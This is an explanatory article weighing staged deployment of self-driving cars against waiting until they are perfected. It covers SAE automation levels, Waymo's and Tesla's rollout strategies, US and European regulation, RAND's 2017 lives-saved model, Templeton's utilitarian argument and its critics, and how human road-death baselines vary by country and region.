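# Staged deployment of self-driving cars versus waiting until they are perfected

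## Who does the driving, and what staged deployment means

In automated driving, a computer system does some or all of the work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Such systems already run on public roads in the United States, Europe and China, and none is free of faults. People disagree about whether companies should have released them yet. Some engineers, researchers and companies favour release in stages. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone, and supporters of staged release argue that every year spent perfecting the system in private leads to deaths that could have been prevented. They also argue that a company can keep the new risk small by starting small. Critics answer that staged release makes avoidable risk seem normal and leaves drivers to take the blame when the system fails.

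The dispute is harder to follow because people use "self-driving" for two different products. The word covers both cars that need a person at the wheel to supervise and cars that don't.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels that matter here differ in who must watch the road.

With partial automation (Level 2), the human remains the driver and must watch the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes an Uber driver in San Francisco who relies on Tesla's software for about 95% of his driving. On one trip, it took the car through neighbourhood streets, past a construction zone and up Twin Peaks, then parked. He was still the driver, and California law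 forbids him to text at the wheel. A cabin camera checks whether he is watching the road; earlier versions of the software relied on the driver moving the steering wheel from time to time.

In conditional automation (Level 3), the system watches the road and the human may look away, but must take over when the system signals. Mercedes-Benz sold the best-known example, Drive Pilot. German regulators approved it at the end of 2021, making it the first Level 3 system in series production that owners could legally use on the road, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese trade report. With the system on, the driver could watch a video, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for a crash. In the United States, the system could be used only on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada, at no more than 40 miles an hour, in daylight and good weather, and with legible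 lane markings, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The car also needed another vehicle to follow, and the driver had ten seconds to resume control after a request, as EVMagz reports. In ten seconds, a car covers about 180 metres at 40 miles an hour and more than 330 metres at 120 km/h. The system has to drive that whole distance alone while the person stops watching a film and works out what is going on.

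Few private buyers can get Level 3 any more. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it unveiled in January 2026, and that BMW does not offer its own system on the revised 7 Series, citing weak demand, though it continues development. S&P Global (2026) puts the price of such systems, which kept switching off, at €6,000 to €7,000. Mercedes had earlier told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 successor for speeds up to 81 miles an hour, but by November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was talking of skipping Level 3 and building Level 4 cars after 2030. China is still moving slowly towards Level 3. Its industry ministry approved the first two models in December 2025, and one of them, an Arcfox saloon, is running as a pilot fleet on designated routes, according to Xinhua's *Chinese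 smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). In December 2026 the carmaker BYD obtained a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

A driverless car (Level 4) does all the driving within set conditions, and no human has to watch the road or stand by to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the leading American service. A passenger hails a car with an app, and it arrives with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff do assist the cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 instances in the company's California filing for the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every 200 miles. No one has built a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could.

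A car can seem very capable and still be at Level 2, because the level numbers don't measure skill. Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system that changes lanes in cities, crosses junctions and responds to traffic lights, none of which Drive Pilot attempted. The new system can attempt them because a human is there to catch its errors. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would have to add fully redundant steering, braking and power before it could let that human look away.

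From Level 3 upwards, any claim that a car is safe applies only to the roads, speeds, weather and places for which the maker designed the system. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For instance, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure comes from five metropolitan areas and does not show how safe its cars would be on a mountain road in a snowstorm.

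### What a company can stage

Staged deployment means releasing self-driving cars in steps, each wider than the last and each dependent on the results of the one before. The second condition matters more, because a company that sells more cars every year is staging its deployment only if bad results would delay the next step.

A company can expand the area where its cars drive, the conditions they drive in, the number of cars, and the share of driving done without human supervision. It can expand some of these without expanding the others.

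Staged deployment is easiest to see in where the cars operate. Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities by one count (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Within one week in late October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra territory in five areas it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

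A company can add new driving conditions without expanding its service area. In August 2026 Waymo opened its Dallas service to anyone with the app, but not on the city's freeways. It still planned to test driverless cars there without public passengers, which it called the final step before offering freeway routes. A company can also reverse such steps. Earlier that year Waymo had halted freeway driving for more than two months, and when it resumed at the end of July, it restored access gradually.

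The number of vehicles is also a separate matter. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and just over 500 in Phoenix, although the Phoenix service area is slightly larger. Adding cars to familiar streets doesn't introduce new kinds of street, but it does reveal rare faults sooner. A fault that appears once in ten million miles would be expected about three times in the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. A trial fleet of fifty cars, each driven as much, might go three years without encountering it.

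Waymo also reduces supervision in stages. In a new city, it first drives with a specialist behind the wheel. It then removes the specialist but carries only employees, later admits people from a waiting list, and finally opens the service to everyone. The pace varies. In July, Waymo announced that the employee stage would soon begin in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and by early September it had started carrying members of the public in three of the four. In Houston, Waymo took six months to go from the first invitations to a service open to all, and carried more than 100,000 riders from the waiting list in that time. When Waymo fitted its driving system to a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put a specialist behind the wheel again.

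This sequence introduces both the car and its passengers in stages. Passengers who are employees or volunteers have some idea of the risks, but pedestrians and other drivers in Tampa did not sign up to take part.

### Two routes to a car without a driver

Tesla and Waymo both want cars that need no driver, and they stage different things to get there.

Tesla's main route is the supervised one. It sells FSD, a Level 2 feature, to private owners everywhere it can and plans to remove the human supervision once the software is good enough. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued for cheap hardware, a very large number of cars, and the driving data those cars produce. FSD had 1.74 million active paying users at the end of September 2026, two-thirds more than a year before, according to a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results, *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026). Tesla has promised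 unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Other makers sell Level 2 features in far greater numbers, but these are usually simpler and sold without Tesla's stated goal of removing supervision. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had some form of Level 2 by July 2026.

On the driverless route, Waymo removes the driver from the start, but only in a small area that it then expands. It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. FSD has more than 400 paying users for each car in Waymo's current fleet. But Waymo's cars are heavily used. They gave 1.53 million rides in California in September alone, and by the end of June had driven more than 270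 million miles without a driver in the five areas that Waymo's safety analysis covers.

Tesla also runs a small driverless taxi service, so the division between the companies is not absolute. By the end of September the service had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision, a distance Waymo's cars drive in California in less than a week.

Defenders of the supervised route can say that it brings the benefits of automation to ordinary owners now, at a modest price, and that an experienced human supervises the software while it improves. This argument assumes that the human is paying attention. The driverless route does not depend on that, because nobody in the car has to supervise. But the car must be good enough to drive itself from the first day, and for years most people live outside the area it serves.

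A good crash record for supervised cars does not show how safe the software would be on its own, because it measures the driver and the software together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Level 2 system makes one mistake bad enough to cause a crash every 10,000 miles, and the supervising driver catches 99 out of 100. Together they crash once every million miles. Without the driver, the same software would crash a hundred times as often. Now suppose the software improves to one such mistake every 100,000 miles, but drivers who have grown used to a reliable machine catch only nine in ten. Together they still crash once every million miles, so nobody could tell from the crash record alone that the software had become much better and the drivers much worse at catching its mistakes.

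Likewise, even if Waymo has few crashes, its record cannot show whether Tesla owners watch the road, because no one in a Waymo has to. Someone who defends FSD by citing Waymo's results, or attacks Waymo by citing a crash in a supervised Tesla, is using evidence about the wrong product.

### Who gives permission

In the United States, vehicle makers certify for themselves that their products meet federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. For example, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and in October Tesla still owed NHTSA answers to 21 requests about how it had certified the cars, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

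Some states add their own permits. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a Waymo expansion that covers 18 counties. The company had previously reported on five. Waymo said it would expand into the new territory gradually. This permit limits where Waymo can operate, and the company decides how quickly to expand within those limits.

In Europe, by contrast, an authority must approve a type of vehicle, or a system within it, before the maker may sell it. Two United Nations regulations govern the systems discussed here. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 and now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but each country has to write it into national law before anyone may use such a system on its roads. S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have. Regulation 171 covers advanced Level 2 systems, under which the driver stays responsible and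 the car must monitor the driver constantly. These supervised systems face lower legal hurdles, which is one reason they have spread faster than Level 3. Tesla had approval for FSD in nine EU countries by October 2026, with more than 100,000 users.

Neither arrangement includes an examination like the one a human learner has to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, point out that no systematic programme independently tests how driverless cars behave in traffic, and that outsiders can see little of the companies' own test procedures. They propose a two-part test. The first part would check basic competence in prepared situations, such as another car cutting in, much as a driving test does. The second would estimate the car's crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic within its operating conditions.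 Crashes are so rare that a plain simulation would take billions of miles, so this one makes dangerous encounters more frequent than in real life and adjusts the estimated crash rate to compensate. Until regulators adopt a test like this, the results on which each new stage of deployment depends will come largely from the company that wants to expand.

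## The argument against waiting, and the estimate of what delay costs

Supporters of early release start from the deaths that human drivers cause today. Their argument has four premises:

1. Human drivers kill people at a high and known rate.
2. Where the automated system drives, it is already no more dangerous than they are.
3. The system improves faster in use on public roads than it would in private testing.
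4. A company can limit the remaining risk by releasing the system in stages, and can withdraw it if the results are bad.

They conclude that waiting costs lives and buys little.

Releasing a self-driving system that is only as safe as human drivers does neither harm nor good. The benefit has to come from later improvement, so the argument against waiting depends heavily on the claim that the system learns faster in use. Releasing it in stages and being able to withdraw it are safeguards in case someone has misjudged how safe it is.

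### Who has made the argument

Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made an early version of the argument against waiting in *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015). She wanted driverless cars on the road as soon as they were safer than the average human driver, because waiting longer would prolong the risk from human drivers.

The best-known official statement of the argument against waiting is a speech that Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, gave in San Francisco on 20 July 2016. According to NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), he said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and that 94% of crashes could be traced to a human choice or error. "If we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time," he said. He added that each new human driver repeats the mistakes of thousands before, while a lesson from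 one automated car could be shared with all of them. He inferred too much from the 94% figure when he spoke of preventing or softening 19 crashes in every 20, because that would require automated cars to make no mistakes of their own.

Elon Musk published his version of the argument on the same day, in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (Musk, 2016). He was defending Autopilot, then Tesla's Level 2 feature, weeks after news broke of a fatal crash in Florida. He wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or legal liability. As evidence, he cited a national rate of one death every 89 million miles and said that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. At the national rate, about two people would die over that distance, so a record of one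 death or three would be very weak evidence.

The condition "when used correctly" is a bigger problem, because it means comparing careful Autopilot users with all other drivers, including careless ones. If Autopilot itself makes people careless, a fair comparison has to include those who use it badly.

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, gave the fullest version of the argument in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* (2018). He estimated that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 additional deaths in the United States and 300,000 to a million worldwide. He reasoned that use of a new technology grows slowly at first and then quickly, and that a company that starts a year late reaches every later point about a year late. The deaths caused by immature cars would come early, while few are on the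 road, and mature cars would save lives later, when there are many.

Templeton's example is deliberately extreme. A car that killed someone every million miles, 80 times the human rate, would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. If its mature successor drove a trillion miles a year and killed someone every 500 million miles, it would kill 2,000 people a year. Human drivers would kill 12,500 over the same distance, so each year of delay would mean 10,500 more deaths.

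He does not recommend releasing such a car. His policy, which he calls "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", is to take risks where they speed up the work, spend money to reduce risk where possible, and take special care over pedestrians and cyclists. But he wants people who propose caution to have to justify it too. He also concedes that if nobody ever builds a car safer than a human driver, the early deaths will have achieved nothing.

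By late 2025 supporters could argue from results. In a New York Times op-ed that December, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough." In the central passage, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), Slotkin wrote that researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. He thought the evidence for driverless cars called for the same response. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he compared the daily toll of more than 100 road deaths to the loss of a plane full of people, and said that Waymo's data from 100 million miles had looked almost too good to be true.

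In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter, with 18 other clinicians as its first signatories. They asked governments to remove obstacles to driverless cars where the data support it, and criticised efforts to block them in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that they relied on a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had on the same streets. Waymo employees wrote that study. The doctors acknowledge that no other developer publishes the data they would need, and they call for federal rules that would make every company report it. Slotkin says that neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in a self-driving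 company.

Evidence that the system is no worse than human drivers was only hoped for when Rosekind gave his speech, but it had been published by the time of the doctors' letter. It covers only one company's driverless cars, though, and does not apply to the product Musk was defending.

### Whether anyone demands perfection

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) predicts that some people will "inevitably" reject anything short of eliminating all risk. Prominent critics who hold that view are hard to find. A week after Rosekind's speech, a group of consumer advocates, including a former head of NHTSA, wrote to him that he had posed a false choice. They wanted thorough testing and enforceable minimum standards, and they objected to the sale of a product with a known defect. An anonymous critic who argued with Templeton in the comments on his essay would have accepted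 a car with a third to a half as many major crashes as the average driver.

Even a modest safety standard can amount to a demand for perfection if it requires proof that nobody can supply. Deaths are so rare per mile driven that no test fleet could show a lower death rate than human drivers before release, as Kalra warned in 2015. A regulator who insisted on that proof would wait indefinitely.

People debating this question tend to conflate three policies. The strictest bars anyone from releasing a driverless car until it is nearly perfect, which in practice means many times safer than a human driver. A parity rule lets a company sell the car everywhere as soon as it is as safe as the average human driver. Staged release has the company start with a few cars in a small area and justify each expansion with results.

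The deaths caused by human drivers are a strong reason not to wait for near perfection, but they do not settle the choice between releasing self-driving cars at parity with human drivers and releasing them in stages. Rosekind, whom people often quote against perfectionism, rejected parity in the same speech, saying that "equivalency is not good enough". A month earlier, he had suggested that self-driving cars start out twice as safe as conventional vehicles, according to Fortune's *New Federal Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars Coming This July* (2016). In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, treats a net reduction in harm as only the starting point. Neither position conflicts with staged release, because a company can be required to meet any standard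 before it releases its first ten cars, and a higher one before it releases ten thousand.

### RAND's estimate

In November 2017 Kalra and her colleague David Groves estimated the harm that waiting would cause. They modelled self-driving cars, which they called highly automated vehicles.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars, and takes the difference as the number of lives saved or lost. For the future without them, the user enters how much more Americans will drive each year and how the death rate per mile will change as ordinary cars and drivers improve. For the future with them, the user adds when automated cars are released, how quickly their share of miles grows, where that share levels off, and how much extra travel they cause. The user also enters how safe the cars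 are at release, how quickly they improve after that, and whether cars already sold improve through software upgrades. The model calculates what follows from these guesses, and Kalra and Groves stress that it doesn't predict any of them.

Kalra and Groves then compared three rules for letting consumers buy the cars: release at 10% safer than the average human driver, at 75% safer, or at 90% safer. They ran the comparison across 500 possible futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the findings. In the short term, the 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions. In the long term, it saved more in every combination they tried, often by more than half a million. Waiting saved nearly as many lives only where cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

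Agreement across 500 futures shows that the ranking does not depend on one lucky guess. But the futures are combinations of assumptions that the same two researchers chose, not observations. If all of them leave something out, such as a public revolt against the cars, running more of them won't reveal it.

RAND illustrated the result with two scenarios, in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

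| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives than late release, and much of that gap comes from the head start in sales. Although buyers adopt the cars faster in the late scenario, the cars don't account for 80% of miles driven until 2070, ten years later than in the early scenario. Faster learning can't explain the whole gap, because the early-release cars become nearly perfect in 2035, only five years before the late-release cars go on sale.

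RAND's 2017 dates now look too early. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and at the end of 2026 driverless travel in the United States is still, for nearly everyone, a taxi ride in certain cities. All the driverless miles in Waymo's safety analysis up to June 2026 add up to less than one ten-thousandth of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. Many others also expected driverless cars too soon. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* describes a timeline of missed deployment promises, which the engineer Eric Paul Dennis compiled from company announcements and statements by chief executives.

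Perfectionist regulators probably did not cause most of this delay. No federal rule required American companies to wait until their cars were nearly flawless. The engineering took longer than people expected, and a more permissive threshold would not have let companies deploy cars that nobody had yet managed to build.

RAND's scenarios also assume that a car released early is only 10% safer than a human driver. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes is above RAND's 75% threshold. If deaths turn out to fall by as much, which the record cannot yet show, cities deciding whether to admit Waymo would be considering a much safer car than the one RAND assumed for early release. Another company could still ask them to admit a car that is only 10% safer.

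People who cite the 1.1 million figure tend to leave out that Kalra did not adopt the model's ranking as her policy. She said that a backlash against a crash by even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, and her report with Groves also suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives.

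RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. According to RAND, neither he nor the companies had any influence on the work, which RAND paid for itself and sent out for peer review. The connection is a reason to check the assumptions, which anyone can change in the published model.

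### The arithmetic on a small scale

A simple formula captures the core of the calculation:

**deaths avoided per year = annual deaths × share of miles × safety gain**

The share is the fraction of all driving done by automated cars, and the safety gain is the fraction by which their death rate is below the human rate. The gain is negative if automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers. With 40,000 deaths a year, close to the current American toll, the formula gives these results.

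| Share of miles | 10% more dangerous | 10% safer | 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 more deaths | 40 fewer | 320 fewer |
| 10% | 400 more | 400 fewer | 3,200 fewer |
| 50% | 2,000 more | 2,000 fewer | 16,000 fewer |

To simplify Templeton's reasoning, suppose a company releases the more dangerous car, which drives 1% of all miles for three years and causes 120 extra deaths. Suppose the experience also brings all later progress forward by a year, including the date when cars 80% safer than humans drive half of all miles. Counting up to a fixed later date, there is then one more year of full-scale benefit, which saves 16,000 lives. On these numbers, releasing even a car known to be worse than human drivers saves lives overall.

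If engineers can learn just as much from simulation and from test drives with trained supervisors, early release no longer brings improvements forward, and the more dangerous car kills 120 people for no benefit. Releasing the car that is 10% safer still saves 120 lives over the three years, so it is better than waiting, but the total benefit falls from more than 16,000 lives to those 120. A head start could save more than that if customers and factories need years to adjust, an assumption that accounts for much of RAND's result. If they adjust quickly and learning does not depend on release, a short delay loses few lives.

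The formula also assumes that each automated mile replaces an average human-driven mile. Templeton's anonymous critic doubted this because early driverless cars mostly work as taxis, so they replace professional drivers, who he wrote are probably less likely to be drunk than the average driver. If so, early driverless cars will save fewer lives than the formula suggests, whatever the right human baseline is.

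### Supervised cars fall outside the estimate

RAND's figures don't apply to Autopilot or its successor, FSD, because the model treats safety as a property of the car alone, while the safety of a Level 2 car also depends on its driver. Such features required a separate study, *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023).

A defender of supervised features can answer that the argument against waiting suits these features especially well. Musk wrote in 2016 that Tesla's cars were already gathering more than three million miles of experience a day. He thought regulators would want six billion miles, which would have taken about five and a half years at that pace, and no fleet of test cars could have gathered miles nearly as fast.

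But selling a feature to every willing owner also weakens Templeton's reassurance about early deaths. He expects few of them because immature cars drive few miles, and a feature sold that widely would soon drive many. If a supervised feature made driving 10% more dangerous and drove a tenth of all miles, it would add 400 deaths a year. Justifying wide sale therefore requires direct evidence that ordinary owners supervise the feature well.

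### How much a car has to learn in public

Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that self-driving cars improve mainly by encountering new roads, weather and situations, and that small test fleets with safety drivers gain this experience slowly. Templeton agreed, writing that simulators and test tracks help less than real roads, and that perfecting these tools would take years in which people die.

Templeton's critic replied that a car can watch and record human behaviour without being in control. Templeton's own evidence partly supports the critic. By the end of 2018, Templeton wrote, Waymo had driven ten million miles with only one minor accident that was its fault, and it had only begun to make some runs without safety drivers. Waymo evidently learned a great deal on public roads while a trained person sat ready to intervene. Those who argue against waiting must also show that removing that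 person and admitting the public teaches companies things they could not learn any other way.

Some lessons do seem to require deployment. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites an estimate by Henry Liu, the University of Michigan engineer who led the work on behavioural testing, that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements involving automated cars happen in situations that are routine for people. Engineers may not think to simulate situations that people find easy. One Waymo car drove through an active police scene where officers had their guns drawn. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and blocked major junctions. Fifty test cars could have revealed that the software handled dark signals badly, but it took a large fleet to jam the city and hold up the people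 behind it.

Changes to the software do not always improve it. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they had been driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might be responsible. Waymo did not address that directly, but said it tests every major update rigorously. Templeton himself warns that complex software often breaks when people try to fix it. Safety may well improve over time, but RAND's two scenarios leave out any periods when it falls.

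### A crash that delays everyone

The same calculation can include Kalra's worry about a backlash, which matters less the more early release speeds up learning. If learning doesn't depend on release, the car that is 10% safer saves 120 lives in its first three years. Suppose a scandal would set the whole technology back by a year, resulting in 16,000 more deaths. A 1 in 133 chance that early release causes such a scandal is then enough to cancel the gain. If early release also speeds up learning by a year, the gain is 16,120 lives, and even a scandal that was certain to happen would not quite cancel it.

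Two accidents have severely tested the industry. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended its programme. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car dragged her 20 feet to the kerb. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, but Waymo kept growing. Templeton noticed that several deaths on Autopilot had not visibly slowed Tesla's sales either. On this record, a scandal is more likely to destroy one company than to stop the technology, although no driverless car has yet killed a child in circumstances that everyone blames on the software.

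Templeton points out that if public anger counts as a harm, a pure utilitarian would worry more about the publicity from early deaths than about the deaths themselves, because those deaths are so few compared with the lives at stake later. A company that reasoned this way would have a motive to hide its failures. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the dragging. If the aim is to avoid a collapse of trust, concealment is far riskier than a few months of extra testing.

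### More driving, and cheaper ways to save lives

David Zipper, a senior fellow at MIT who writes about transport policy, accepts for the sake of argument that driverless cars will be safer per mile, but points out that people may travel further if they can sleep or work on the way, and that taxis also drive around empty. If the cars crash 20% less per mile and total driving rises by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Riders switching from buses and trains would make the result worse, because public transport is exceptionally safe. The National Academies likewise warn in a chapter on automated vehicles that privately owned driverless cars could increase miles travelled, though they call much of the chapter's discussion speculative.

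The objection is serious for a car that is only slightly safer than a human driver. An 11% rise in driving would cancel a 10% safety gain. But for a car with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, driving would have to increase more than fivefold to cancel the gain. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, according to Zipper, so a mile of passenger travel takes about two miles of driving. Even then, injury crashes per passenger mile would be 64% lower than for a private car that never runs empty. RAND's model had an input for extra travel, but the low threshold Kalra and Groves tested leaves little room for error in estimating that travel.

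Zipper's other objection is that money and attention could go to other safety measures instead. Governments could require devices that stop drivers from exceeding the speed limit, restrict the size of SUVs and pickup trucks, install speed cameras, and build roundabouts and protected bicycle lanes. Many of these measures are cheap and quick, and there is good evidence that they work. He reports that Helsinki and Oslo, neither of which has driverless taxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death.

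If such measures halved American road deaths, every figure in the table above would halve, and so would the harm from delaying driverless cars. That is an excellent reason to adopt the measures, but it does little to justify holding the cars back, because Waymo's investors would not otherwise be paying for roundabouts. Zipper agrees that a country can do both, and the doctors behind the open letter say that driverless cars are no replacement for other safety efforts. But Zipper worries that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular decisions about speed and street design. Overselling the cars could cause such delays even in a city that doesn't have any yet.

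### Whether dying patients justify an untested drug

Adding up deaths leaves out who dies and who decided to take the risk. Templeton's critic objected that nobody may kill four innocent people to prevent 10,000 other deaths. Templeton answered that the developers intend to kill no one and are imposing a risk, as every driver does. He wrote that truck drivers kill about 4,000 people a year in the United States, and that society tolerates this partly because trucks deliver goods sooner than rail. He thought a much smaller, temporary risk was easier to defend when its purpose is to make the roads safer.

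His answer works well only for a car that already puts the public at less risk than the driver it replaces. It also assumes that the risk falls on roughly the same people as before. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that society might reject a change that reduced deaths in cars but increased deaths of cyclists, even if total deaths fell. RAND's totals would not show such a shift in risk.

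Both sides draw comparisons with medicine. Schneier sets Slotkin's op-ed beside a passage by a co-author of the then forthcoming *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who writes that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths as tests of automated cars have. A company testing a cancer drug cannot escape the rules by pointing out that people are dying of cancer anyway.

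Several of Schneier's readers replied that this misunderstands drug trials. Patients die in many trials, and researchers stop a trial if the death rate is higher among patients who get the drug than in a control group who don't. The readers are right that a count of deaths in driverless cars doesn't justify a halt by itself, because it has to be compared with the number human drivers would have caused over the same miles.

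The author's point about rules still holds after the correction. Patients volunteer for a trial, and the drug cannot harm people who never take it, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car did not agree to take part. Trials assign drugs at random, whereas Waymo chooses the streets its cars drive on, and its own staff wrote the study that the doctors cite. Slotkin's appeal to early stopping has the same weakness. When researchers end a trial early because a drug works, they apply a rule they wrote before they saw the results, usually on the advice of a committee independent of the manufacturer.

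Templeton adds that testing drugs before approval also does terrible harm, because patients die while a working treatment goes through its trials. He thinks people accept these deaths because the disease, rather than an official, causes them. But without trials, doctors would often not know which treatments work. Developers who test a car in private until it is nearly perfect learn much less from the delay, since some faults appear only in traffic. They can learn as much from an early release as from a trial only if someone decides in advance which results would stop it.

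## Safer than which human driver

Deciding in advance which results should stop a rollout requires a standard to judge them by. The usual standard is the human driver, but human drivers differ so much that the same self-driving car can be safer than one kind of driver and more dangerous than another.

### What the averages are

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). The newest estimate, for January to June 2026, is 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, the second-lowest half-year rate on record, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* (2026). NHTSA will revise both estimates slightly as police reports come in.

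The rate has been falling since 2021, when it reached 1.38 during the pandemic. A car 20% safer than the average driver of 2021 would only match the average driver of 2025.

The figure also depends on which deaths are counted. For the same half-year, *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the non-profit National Safety Council (NSC), gives a rate of 1.12. The NSC includes deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths on private property such as car parks, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The two rates differ by about 10%, which is as large as the safety margin in RAND's early-release scenario. A company could therefore appear to meet that margin by using NHTSA's definition for deaths involving its own cars and the NSC's for all others.

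Matching British drivers would be much harder than matching American ones. In 2024 Great Britain had 1,602 road deaths, or 0.47 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the Department for Transport. The American rate was 1.19. British deaths fell to 1,538 in 2025, according to TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation. Norway's rate is about 0.31, calculated from figures in the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025). Roads, vehicles and speeds account for part of these differences, so the rates don't measure drivers' skill alone. Still, a car that only matched the American average would be a poor candidate for release in Britain or Norway.

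Zipper (2026) points out in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* that the United States and Czechia have the same death rate per mile driven, yet Americans are more than twice as likely as Czechs to die on the road because they drive much further. Deaths per mile are the right measure of whether a self-driving car drives better than a person, but deaths per person are a better measure of whether the cars make a country safer, because they also reflect any extra driving.

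### Averages within the average

In 2024 the American death rate was 1.56 on rural roads and 1.01 on urban ones, according to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026). The urban rate was 0.81 in 2015, so a driverless taxi company would find it easier to beat today's city drivers than those of a decade ago. States differ even more. In the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated rates of 0.47 for Minnesota and 1.60 for Mississippi. If cars with the national rate of 0.99 did all the driving, they would save many lives in Mississippi but double the death rate in Minnesota. Waymo reduces this problem by comparing its cars with drivers in the places where it operates.

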